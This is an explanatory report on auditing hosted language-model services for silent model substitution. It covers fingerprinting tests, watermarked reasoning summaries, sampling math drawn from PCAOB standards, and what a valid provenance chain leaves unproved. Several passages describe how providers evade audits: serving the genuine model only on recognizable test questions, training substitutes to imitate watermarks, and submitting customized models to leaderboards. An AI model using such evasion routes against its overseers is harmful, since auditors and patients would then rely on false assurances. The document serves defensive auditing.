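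To measure the error rates, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three of which substituted a different model for the one they claimed to serve. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3 percent of tests and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7 percent and missed 18.7 percent.

LLMmap identified the three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered only about 37 percent of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 83.8 percent for the official version. The cause was not established, so an auditor who wants to know whether a service is fit for medical use has to test its medical answers as well as its identity.

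Gateways, which sell many companies' models through one account, can also cause errors by shortening a conversation. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. In one test, a 25-turn conversation, the user states a preference early, changes it midway and asks for it at the end. A gateway that silently drops old messages to save money can fail this test even if it uses the right model. In a clinic, the dropped message might mention an allergy. Lin and colleagues report silent model substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from published prices.

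### Testing the choice between equivalent tools

Providers often add their own system prompt. This changes the wording of the answers even though the weights are the same, so a test based on wording can wrongly indicate that an honest provider has swapped the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried three added system messages on each of five models. Model Equality Testing made this error in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank-based test in 8. For three of the models, adding a single space as the system message was enough to cause the error in Model Equality Testing.

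AgentProv uses tool calls instead, as Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 vendors did. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and asks it to schedule a meeting. Models learn different preferences in training. The auditor gives 20 such tasks 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools, and adds up the squared differences between the service's choices and the claimed model's. These 1,000 requests typically cost less than $1. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models, but wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases with an added system message.

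AgentProv accepted seven of nine endpoints offered through OpenRouter, while the rank-based test accepted two and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Five of the endpoints counted more input tokens than the researchers sent, which suggests hidden prompts. But nobody outside the providers knows what the endpoints ran, so these results can't show which test was right. AgentProv also found no difference between nine OpenAI models accessed through OpenRouter and the same models accessed directly from OpenAI.

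Ignoring the system prompt is useful only if the auditor is checking the weights. If the provider had quietly added the line "mention diabetes where relevant", the hospital would want the audit to catch this, and AgentProv might well miss it. AgentProv is also less reliable when a provider mixes models. It detected the substitution when the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answered 60 percent of requests in place of GPT-4o, but not when it answered half.

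### Separating permitted changes from substitution

An honest provider may also switch off a model's reasoning to save time, or load an official 8-bit version. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for services that write code. When an honest service ran Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test rejected the service in every audit.

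Collecting more data makes false accusations more common, because the difference between an honest service and the default configuration is real and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with the default configuration alone, false accusations rose from 23.7 to 37.0 percent as the audit grew fourfold. A looser threshold doesn't help either, because some permitted settings changed the model's behavior more than serving a 4-bit copy did, so a threshold loose enough to accept them also accepted the copy.

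CertClaim starts from a "deployment contract", a list of the configurations that the provider may use. The auditor collects results from the genuine model in each one, compares the service with all of them, and rejects the claim only if none fits. One configuration must also account for all the evidence together. Suppose there are two permitted configurations and two kinds of evidence, with these invented p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if the service is honest):

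| Permitted configuration | How the agent works through a task | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.30 |

With two kinds of evidence, each p-value must stay above 0.025 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Each configuration fails on one kind of evidence, so the auditor rejects the claim. If the auditor had chosen the best configuration separately for each kind, the p-values would have been 0.40 and 0.30, and the substitute would have passed.

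Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models in 18 settings. The false-accusation rate was statistically consistent with the 5 percent limit in every setting, and at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent the method detected 97 percent of substitutes on average. It was also better at detecting mixtures of models. When a cheaper model handled about a quarter of the traffic, the method detected it from one batch of tasks in 71 to 100 percent of audits, depending on the claimed model.

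The audit still missed most blends of the coding model Devstral with small amounts of its predecessor's weights. A provider that recognizes the audit can also evade it. When the genuine model answered half of the separate test questions, detection of a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15 percent.

The AgentProv and CertClaim studies report different false positive rates for AgentProv. Wang and colleagues found no false positives when they compared 36 models with themselves. Lu and colleagues reimplemented AgentProv from the paper, and their version wrongly flagged 20 percent of honest services even in the default configuration. Each team was promoting its own method, so an auditor should measure the error rate on a service known to be honest before accusing anyone.

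The hospital could build a deployment contract from the manifests it has approved. It would have to choose them carefully, because including a manifest with 4-bit weights would make a 4-bit model permissible. The auditor would also need access to the genuine model in every permitted configuration.

### Marks in reasoning summaries

Some providers hide a hosted model's full reasoning and show the user a short summary. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes putting a watermark in that summary. The provider has to take part in the setup, but afterwards the auditor needs no logs or weights.

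The auditor uses a secret key to select about 30 percent of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. A small adapter trains the model to use its selected tokens more often in summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the selected tokens, C, and computes

Z = (C − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine 200-token summaries contain 90 selected tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with only 62 scores −3.5, so the claimed model is unlikely to have written it.

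In tests with four small models, the method detected an average of 97.5 to 100 percent of substitutions, depending on the task type, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Heavy rewriting of the summaries reduced the detection rate to 79 percent on mathematics tasks. A substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries went undetected up to 63 percent of the time.

Unlike the other tests, this one can produce a result from a single response, but the result applies only to the summary. A provider could use a smaller model to write the letter and the approved model to write the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the answer needs separate evidence if different systems produce the two texts.

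### A verdict on a service over a period

The other tests can't settle the complaint about the letter of October 14. Most of them need a hundred or more answers because each answer gives little information. In the tablet example, "twice" is only 1.7 times as likely to come from the substitute as from the claimed model. The auditor also collects these answers during the test, using new prompts, so an audit in December can't show which model wrote a letter in October. If an overloaded server used a smaller model for one morning in October, even weekly tests could miss it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also warn that a reseller that passes during one period may fail later.

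A failed test doesn't prove misconduct. Wang and colleagues stress that it shows a difference in behavior, which the serving configuration could also have caused.

The hospital could send the same set of prompts every week through its own account, using invented patients, and compare the answers with those from earlier weeks. If the answers change in the week that the manifest's hash changes, the auditor can narrow down the cause by looking up which component the provider replaced. If the answers change while the hash stays the same, the manifest may be false or may leave out a component, or a server may be faulty. If that happened in the week of October 14, the auditor would have good reason to ask for a re-run of record 48,213.

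## How many outputs must an audit sample, and what does a clean sample show?

Re-running record 48,213 could show whether the listed configuration wrote that letter, but the hospital will also want to know how many of October's other letters have the same fault. Its auditor can't open 100,000 patient files, but can draw letters at random and follow each one through the provenance chain.

### The audit step by step

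Suppose the auditor draws 300 letters and takes each one through six steps:

| Step | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw a letter from the mail system or a patient's file and find its run record | A letter with no record, or two letters that share one | Outputs that never reached either place |
| 2. Hash the request and the response with their secret random values | Text that someone changed after the run | Which model wrote the text |
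| 3. Look up the manifest by its hash | A manifest that is missing, or that nobody approved for that day | A component that the provider left off the list |
| 4. Fetch each component and hash it | A lost, damaged or swapped file | Whether the server loaded that file, or what a remote tool did |
| 5. Verify the signatures and the record's place in the log | A forged record, or one that the provider changed after anchoring it | A false record that the provider signed and logged on time |
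| 6. Re-run some of the letters | A different model, precision or seed | False patient data in the request, or a bad letter from the approved model |

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. An auditor can't look up a manifest hash for a letter that has no record, or re-run a model whose weights the provider has deleted.

Some of these steps don't need a sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies, and its *AS 1105* suggests examining every item where auditors can automate the check. The hash comparisons qualify, since Zhou's software checked a 100,000-record log in seconds. Step 4 is also small because October's letters share a few manifests, so the auditor may have to fetch only a dozen or so files.

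Sampling matters most for step 1, where a person may have to open patients' files, and for step 6. A re-run takes little computing time, but it lets the auditor see everything the model read about a patient. If the provider keeps its weights secret and has to compute a proof instead, the computing time is considerable too.

### Starting from letters or from records

The auditor could also draw 300 run records from the provider's log and look for their letters, but this would test a different claim. *AS 1105* distinguishes occurrence, the claim that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. The auditor could use the sample of records to find one whose letter doesn't exist or has different text, but would have to start from the letters to find a letter without a record.

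The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, explains that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omissions. For example, to look for sales that a company made but never recorded, they can sample its shipping documents. The hospital's equivalents are the mail system and the patient files.

In the earlier example, the provider had 99,640 run records for 100,000 letters. An auditor who drew 300 letters from the mail system would have a 66 percent chance of picking at least one of the 360 unrecorded ones, but would find none by working from the log, even after checking all 99,640 records.

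Microsoft's Copilot had a gap of this kind until August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot could use a file's contents in an answer while the audit event left out the file's name. According to AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers of the fix. An auditor who started from the log would have had no reason to look for the missing name, but one who started from an answer could have noticed that it drew on a particular file and then not found that file in the log.

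The list of models can have gaps too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to get a full inventory of the models that a provider developed or modified, and to compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. They draw a sample only after this comparison. The hospital's auditor could likewise compare the provider's manifests with its deployment logs to find software that went live without a new manifest.

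### The sample size

Let q be the share of letters with a fault that the audit would recognize. One random letter is free of the fault with probability 1 − q, and n letters are all free of it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty letter is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor sets this to 0.95 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

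| Faulty share | Faulty letters in 100,000 | Sample for a 95 percent chance | Chance of finding one in 300 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | 3% |

The total number of letters doesn't appear in the formula, so a hospital with a million letters would need the same sample sizes. The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same letter twice, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of the total. In the last row, an auditor who never repeats a letter needs only about 25,900.

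In a similar example from the PCAOB, auditors who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent and find no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. By the formula, if the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain at least one deviation 95.4 percent of the time.

A clean sample of 300 letters is good evidence that the faulty share is below 1 percent, because a share of 1 percent or more would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. It gives little evidence that the month had no faults, since a month with 100 faulty letters would still produce a clean sample about three times in four. If only one patient's letter were wrong, the sample would include it 0.3 percent of the time, so a clean audit can't settle that patient's complaint.

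If the auditor finds one faulty letter in 300, the best estimate of the faulty share is 0.33 percent, but at 95 percent confidence it could be as high as about 1.6 percent. To accept one fault and still conclude that the share is below 1 percent, the auditor needs a sample of 473 letters and must set that rule before drawing it. An auditor who keeps adding letters until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95 percent confidence in it.

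### Checks that miss some faulty letters

So far we have assumed that the auditor recognizes every faulty letter in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only a share d of them, the calculation must use q × d in place of the faulty share q. With a faulty share of 1 percent and a check that catches 90 percent of faulty letters, the required sample rises from 299 to 332.

Many checks are much weaker than that for a single response. *IMMACULATE* measures how far the scores in the provider's run differ from those of a full-precision reference model. With a threshold meant to raise at most one false alarm in 100,000 requests, it caught 42 to 99 percent of individual responses from a smaller model, depending on the model and the task. For responses from an 8-bit version, it caught only 1.3 to 10.3 percent. For a faulty share of 1 percent, the lowest of these rates give very different samples:

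| Check | Faulty letters it catches | Sample for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 100% | 299 |
| The 90 percent example | 90% | 332 |
| *IMMACULATE*, smaller model | 42% | 712 |
| *IMMACULATE*, 8-bit version | 1.3% | About 23,000 |

*IMMACULATE* is designed to detect providers that cheat on at least 10 percent of requests to save money. At that rate, even a check that catches only 1 percent of the bad responses would flag 0.1 percent of all requests, so it needs about 3,000 requests, as in the earlier table.

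A larger sample also produces more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1 percent of sound letters, it will raise at least one alarm in 95 percent of samples of 300 sound letters, so the auditor can't reject a provider over a single alarm. *IMMACULATE* suggests testing 3,000 requests a day and accepting up to three alarms. An honest provider would then fail less than once in ten million days. A provider that cheated on 10 percent of requests, with a check that caught 1 percent of them, would fail on about 35 percent of days and almost certainly at least once within a month.

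The catch rate can also vary with the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that looks for responses to which the claimed model assigns unusually low probability. When 10 percent of 200 requests were substituted, the test detected the substitution in anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of audits, depending on the substitute and the request settings. In one setting, it detected an older model from one host in 69 percent of audits but never detected the same model from another host. Because a published catch rate may not apply to the substitute that the provider would use, the hospital's auditor should have somebody plant letters from several likely substitutes and measure how many the check catches.

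*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) counts separate requests, because the tokens within one response depend on each other. A 400-token letter gives the auditor more evidence about the model that wrote it, but the router may have made only one choice for the whole letter, so longer letters don't make up for a small sample. The paper also finds that as the substituted share q falls, the number of requests needed grows in proportion to 1/q if the substitute's answers are easy to tell apart from the original model's, and to 1/q² if they are hard to tell apart. Detecting a 0.1 percent share instead of a 1 percent share would take ten times as many requests in the easy case and a hundred times as many in the hard one.

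### Zhou's bound on undetected differences

Zhou uses the same calculation in the other direction. Suppose an auditor re-runs n outputs and all of them pass. If the provider's model really fails on a share ε of requests, the chance of this result is (1 − ε)^n. The auditor chooses a small probability α, such as 0.01 for 99 percent confidence, and rules out any ε that would make the result less likely than α. What remains is

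ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

At 99 percent confidence, 50 clean re-runs put an upper limit of about 9 percent on the failure rate. The limit falls to 2.3 percent after 200 clean re-runs and 0.9 percent after 500. Zhou considers 50 prompts per skill practical for a regular audit and describes the result as a safety certificate, meaning that a substitute that keeps passing must behave like the declared model on most requests. For the hospital, up to about 2,300 letters a month could still fail the test after 200 clean re-runs.

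The bound is guaranteed only if the prompts are independent draws from the requests that the service actually receives. If the auditor writes 200 tidy test prompts, the bound applies to prompts like those and may not hold for real referrals full of abbreviations. Drawing the sample from October's letters solves this if every letter has a record, as Zhou's basic design assumes.

The auditor also needs the genuine model for comparison. If the auditor re-runs the letters through the provider's own API, and the provider has replaced the approved model there as well, the audit would compare the substitute with itself and pass it. To rule this out, the auditor needs weights with the right file hash, or a proof against a commitment that somebody has already connected to those weights.

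The hospital's largest problem is deciding what counts as a pass. The bound holds for any threshold, but unrelated models often meet the low threshold Zhou suggests for prose, so the hospital would learn very little from 200 clean re-runs at that level.

Raising the threshold has limited benefit. At the best cutoff Zhou found, 14.6 percent matching characters, the share of genuine pairs that fail and the share of wrong pairs that pass still add up to about 43 percentage points. Even an honest model that failed only 10 percent of the time would pass 50 re-runs in a row only about once in 200 attempts. The bound is therefore more useful with a more accurate test, such as an exact match on fixed hardware or Token-DiFR with a shared seed.

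### Rare routes and faults in clusters

A simple random sample can easily miss a fault that is confined to a rare kind of letter. Suppose 1,000 of October's letters go through the translation agent, and the wrong model writes 50 of them, or 5 percent. A sample of 300 from the whole month would include about three translated letters and have only a 14 percent chance of including at least one of the 50. If the auditor draws another 59 letters from just the translated ones, the chance rises to 95 percent.

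This is stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the letters into groups and draws from each. PCAOB recommends it to reduce the sample size when the items within each group are alike. The auditor has to calculate a separate rate for each group, because the translated letters make up a far larger share of the sample than of the month's letters.

The auditor should group the letters by facts the hospital knows for itself, such as the ward, the language and the hour. The run record also lists the model and the server, but a provider that secretly used a smaller model would have entered the approved one. Grouping by those entries would spread the substituted letters through the largest group, where the auditor is least likely to find them.

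Real faults can also vary greatly from one hour or service to another. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a routing bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Applying the formula to its figures gives these samples:

| Requests for Sonnet 4 | Share misrouted | Sample for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| When the bug began, August 5 | 0.8% | 373 |
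| In the worst hour, August 31 | 16% | 18 |
| On Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| On Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | At least 749,000 |

An auditor who tested 18 random requests from the worst hour would probably have found the bug, but a hospital that used the model through Vertex AI would have needed more than seven months of letters to find it. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server for the next request. If the hospital's letters were routed this way, one ward could receive most of the faulty ones, and 300 sound letters from another ward would be no evidence about the first ward's letters.

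Sampling from only a few days can also miss a brief problem. Suppose a smaller model wrote every letter during four hours on October 14, about 540 letters. A random sample of 300 from the whole month would include at least one of them 80 percent of the time. If the auditor instead chose three days at random and drew 100 letters from each, October 14 would be among those days only about 10 percent of the time. PCAOB therefore advises a method that can select items from the entire period.

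Taking every 333rd letter from a random starting point would be better still, because it gives about 300 letters and can't miss a run of 540 consecutive ones. But anyone who learns the starting point can work out which letters will be checked, so the auditor must keep it secret until the letters and records can no longer be changed.

### Selection that the provider can't predict

A provider that knew which letters the auditor would test could use the approved model for those and a cheaper one for the rest, and a sample of any size would be clean. Financial auditors face a milder version of this. The PCAOB warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when watched, and in *AS 2301* it tells auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable from year to year.

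The hospital can avoid most of the problem by drawing from letters that already exist. It first numbers October's letters and gives the auditor a hash of the list. The provider then submits the tree head of its log to the witnesses. Only after both steps does the auditor generate a random value, for instance by rolling dice in front of both parties, and compute the letter numbers from it:

letter i = 1 + ( H(random value + i) mod 100,000 ).

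Here "mod" means the remainder after division. Both parties can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody picked the letters by hand. The provider can no longer change the model that wrote them, and any change to the records would conflict with the tree head.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to parts of a model's calculation, argues that much of their value comes from deterring cheats, who have to act before knowing which parts the client will check. It gives the chance of detection as roughly 1 − (1 − π)^k, where π is the share of items checked and k is the number of faulty ones. If 100 letters are faulty and 0.3 percent of all the letters are checked, the formula again gives 26 percent.

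*IMMACULATE* achieves something similar with live requests. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after the response has arrived, when the provider has already committed to values from the run. This works only if the provider can't recognize the auditor's account or writing style, which is easier to ensure with letters about real patients.

The auditor should still examine letters that look suspicious, including the one in the patient's complaint. But the PCAOB states that auditors can't project results from hand-picked items to the whole population. If five of ten letters patients complained about are faulty, that doesn't mean half of October's letters are. For the same reason, 20 sound letters chosen by the provider are no evidence about the rest.

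### Missing file, honest update or substitution

When a link in the chain fails, the auditor has to find out why. The main possibilities leave different evidence:

| Cause | What the auditor finds | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file | The record has a hash, but the provider can't supply the file | A copy with that hash turns up in a backup or at the publisher |
| Honest update | A component's hash differs from the approved one | A logged approval from before the first letter that used the new version, and a re-run that fits it |
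| Substitution | The letter doesn't fit the listed model, or the file is a different one and no logged change explains it | The letter fits another model, and letters from the same server or hour fail too |

If the provider has deleted version 7 of the adapter, the auditor can use any copy with the hash 51fa…b3d0, no matter who kept it. Without a copy, the auditor can't re-run the letters that used the adapter. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count items they can't test as deviations, and consider why they can't test them. If 12 of the 300 letters depend on lost files, the auditor should report 12 deviations rather than drop those letters and report 288 clean ones. Otherwise the provider could improve its result by deleting the files behind its worst letters.

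A damaged file and a swapped one both fail the hash comparison. If the auditor has a good copy, comparing the failed file with it may help show which happened. A file that breaks off halfway is probably damaged, while a complete adapter with different weights is probably another version. A small difference is harder to judge, because someone can alter a model's behavior by editing very few weights.

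When a provider explains a mismatched hash as an honest update, the dates matter most. A letter of October 22 has the manifest hash 8ac3…25be, while the hospital's list of approved manifests still shows d27b…4e90. The two manifests differ only in the edited description of the patient-record lookup. If the new manifest and its approval entered the witnessed log on October 20, before any letter used them, the hospital's list is out of date. If they entered the log in December, after the auditor had asked about the letter, the provider's explanation needs other support.

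A provider can substitute another model without changing any hash. In the letter of October 14, the record, manifest and files all agree, but the re-run shows large gaps between the letter's words and the approved model's choices. Before calling this substitution, the auditor should repeat the test with the provider's chip type and software, because *API-TAIL* notes that honest providers also change settings that affect the text. The auditor can then test the letter against the smaller model the provider keeps for busy periods. If nearly every word fits that model with the recorded seed, that is strong evidence of substitution.

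The re-run can't show whether somebody switched the model on purpose or an overloaded router did it by mistake. The provider's routing logs, software changes and invoices may help answer that. PCAOB advises auditors to consider the cause of deviations as well as how many there are, and to look more widely after an irregularity than after an error. Here the auditor should re-run all 540 or so letters from those four hours, then look for other times in October when the servers were as busy.

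## What does a valid provenance chain leave unproved?

Suppose record 48,213 passes every check. The hashes match, the witnesses have signed the log, and a re-run with the recorded seed reproduces the letter word for word, so the approved configuration produced it. The letter still wrongly mentions diabetes. The hospital, the provider and the patient's lawyer may each draw further conclusions from the valid chain, but those conclusions need evidence that the chain doesn't contain.

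### "The configuration passed its tests, so the score describes this letter"

Suppose a laboratory tested the assistant on 2,000 invented patients in September and found a false diagnosis in 1.5 percent of the letters. The provider can apply that rate to the letter of October 14 only if the laboratory tested the whole configuration that produced the letter, with the same outside data, on patients like the hospital's own.

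Sometimes even the weights differ. On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

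LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version later ranked 32nd, though the gaps between scores are often marginal. In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

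Anyone who downloaded Maverick could have confirmed that every file matched Meta's release. File hashes can verify that a download matches a release, but not that a reported score came from the released model.

A score can also mislead when it belongs to the released version. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before the launch. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the study, and The Decoder reports the site's position that only the final public model enters the rankings.

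The site is now called Arena and has stricter rules. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a ranking before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. It also marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the bias from picking the best version. The policy doesn't require a hash, so for a closed model Arena must rely largely on the company's word. The April version also let companies choose a system prompt, but the later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions that option.

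A prompt can affect a model's output as much as the weights do. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code to shorten its answers. LeadDev reports that it limited responses between tool calls to 25 words. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) confirms that the weights were not affected. A test score from early April therefore didn't describe the code that users got on April 18. Retesting might not have revealed the problem, because Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults behind that spring's complaints.

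An auditor who had both manifests would see an edited prompt, but few manifests list the machine that ran the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on computing resources, with the same Claude model and the same tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under a tight limit, for example, some models run out of memory while installing a large set of libraries, before they write any code. The list of tasks can differ too. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

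Outside data can also raise a score. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, repeated two coding tests after blocking most internet access and hiding each project's history, where an agent might find the published solution. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.8 Max by 9.1 points but that of Opus 4.6 by less than 1. The hospital's assistant relies on outside data from its medicines lookup. If the vendor shortened the metformin entry on October 10, the laboratory tested the assistant with the older, better entry.

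The last requirement is that the invented test patients resemble the real ones. Suppose 90 percent of the test patients had typed files, with errors in 1 percent of their letters, and 10 percent had handwritten notes, with errors in 6 percent. The average error rate in the test is 1.5 percent. If half of the hospital's patients have handwritten notes, the same configuration will make errors in 3.5 percent of their letters.

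### Records that tie a score to a version

To trace a score back to particular weights, somebody has to record each step between training and testing. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute did this in a project that trained DeepSeek-V4 models further to solve planning and scheduling problems. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), published in July, describes five stages: continued pretraining on texts about such problems, fine-tuning on worked examples, conversion of the weights to a standard format, deployment on a server, and evaluation. At the end of each stage, software writes a manifest, stores it with the stage's output and puts a copy in a central registry. It links the stages as follows:

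| Link | How the software makes it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining to fine-tuning | Fine-tuning loaded its starting weights from the location where pretraining had saved them |
| Fine-tuning to converted weights | The converter records the training run and the exact saved state of the model |
| Converted weights to deployment | The program that starts the server reads the manifest stored with the weights |
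| Deployment to evaluation | The evaluator may supply a reference to the deployment manifest |

The registry labels each link by how well the evidence supports it, from "exact manifest" through "path match" to "missing". The link to the evaluation is optional. Without it, the evaluation still produces a score, but nobody can automatically trace that score to specific weights. A path match is weaker evidence than a hash because the paths would still match if somebody had overwritten the saved weights.

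South, Camuto and colleagues had earlier proposed a cryptographic link in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The provider computes a proof for every answer in a test, ties each proof to a hash of its secret weights, and publishes the proofs with the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights can produce it. In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. A language model with 250,000 parameters needed a separate proof for every token, and each proof took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB key. FlashProve has since made proofs for large models far faster.

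South and colleagues identify problems that faster proofs don't solve. If the provider computes the proof only after a challenge, it shows that the weights can produce the answer, not that the provider used them to produce the original answer. A provider could also train a model to do well on the test questions and then serve that same model, which would pass every check and still be bad at the real task.

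The provider could answer most of these objections with a better test. The laboratory would run the exact manifest on requests drawn at random from October's letters, using the tool results that the assistant received at the time, and clinicians would grade the output. The average grade would then describe October's letters well.

It still wouldn't give the chance that this particular letter is wrong, because the patient has complained about it, and patients are more likely to complain about a false diagnosis. Suppose that 1.5 percent of the 100,000 letters contain a false diagnosis, that half of the patients who get one complain, and that one in 1,000 of the other patients complains too. That makes 750 complaints about false diagnoses and about 99 about correct letters, so about 88 percent of the letters that draw complaints are wrong.

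### "The component was loaded, so it caused the error"

The auditor finds that the description of the diabetes follow-up skill was in the model's context on October 14. This does not prove that the skill affected the letter. A component is present if the model could have reached it, and the model used it if it read the text or called the tool. A run record that separates installed skills from activated ones helps to establish both. The component had an effect only if the letter would have been different without it, and somebody has to run the model without it to find that out.

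The auditor can remove the description and generate the letter again with the recorded seed. Suppose the new letter doesn't mention diabetes. That is weak evidence against the description, because any small edit to the prompt, even an extra space, might have tipped a near tie between two tokens. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with many seeds, and replace the description with an unrelated one of the same length instead of just deleting it. The effect is then

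effect = (share of letters with the error, with the component) − (share without it).

Suppose 24 of 200 runs with the original description (12 percent) produce letters that wrongly mention diabetes, compared with 6 of 200 runs with the unrelated one (3 percent). The estimated effect is 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of about 5 points either way. No more than 3 of every 12 faulty letters would have been faulty with the unrelated description too, so the original description probably caused the error on October 14. With only ten runs of each kind, the auditor would have had about a one in five chance of seeing no faulty letters.

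Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. Anthropic measured how extra memory affected scores on SWE-bench, another programming test, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each. It found a difference of 1.54 points between the largest and smallest amounts of memory.

Testing one component at a time can mislead the auditor. If a clinician's saved note also mentions diabetes, removing only the note or only the skill's description may change the output little, because the other is still there. In the Claude Code case, the new instruction caused harm when combined with other prompt changes, so testing the instruction alone could have missed the harm.

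Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe a similar difficulty, in which a system starts giving worse answers during two weeks when its operators rebuilt the document index, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt. The paper proposes tagging every response with the versions of its components, as a run record does, to show whether the decline began with one of the changes. If the changes came too close together for that, the operators would have to test up to eight combinations of old and new versions.

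Matched comparisons can also show what a training stage contributed. *SLAI T-Rex* reports fine-tuning the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without continued pretraining, using the same fine-tuning data and settings. One test checks whether the model sets up an optimization problem with the right structure. The original model scored 34.26 percent, the fine-tuned model 48.73 percent, and the model with both stages 59.39 percent. This comparison gives good reason to credit the continued pretraining with the last 10.7 points, but a manifest that merely listed that stage would not.

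Finding a phrase in the prompt is sometimes almost enough to show that the model copied it from there. If an investigator found "456 Care Road", the odd address from the London man's file, in one example in the prompt and nowhere else in the context, copying would be by far the most likely explanation, even without a re-run. Finding a common word such as "diabetes" would be weaker evidence, because the word could have come from many places.

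### "We have no record, so our system did not write this"

Suppose a patient produces a letter that the hospital can't find in the log. The failed search supports the hospital's denial only if it would probably have found a genuine letter. The provider may never have logged the letter, or a clinician may have edited it so that its hash no longer matches the record. A doctor may also have written it with the same model through a private account, in which case it came from the hospital's staff but not from its system.

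A search would miss some share, m, of the letters the system wrote. If a forged letter never matches a record, a failed search multiplies the odds that the system wrote the letter by m. Suppose the chance was 50 percent before the search. It falls to about 0.4 percent if the search misses only the 360 unrecorded letters in 100,000, but only to about 23 percent if clinicians edit 30 percent of the letters and the log holds only the unedited versions. Both results may be too low for a disputed letter, since letters with mistakes may be more likely than others to lack a record.

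The registry in *SLAI T-Rex* records gaps more carefully. It uses the label "missing" when there isn't enough information to establish a link, including for training runs from before the registry existed. The hospital could likewise report that it found no match, and state which logs and dates it searched and how.

To support a firm denial, the hospital would need a receipt for every letter its mail system sent that day. If the mail system and the printers have no trace of the letter either, forgery becomes much more likely. Evidence of another source, such as a draft of the same letter in someone else's account, would be better still.

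### "The weights have not changed, so they are safe and were trained as described"

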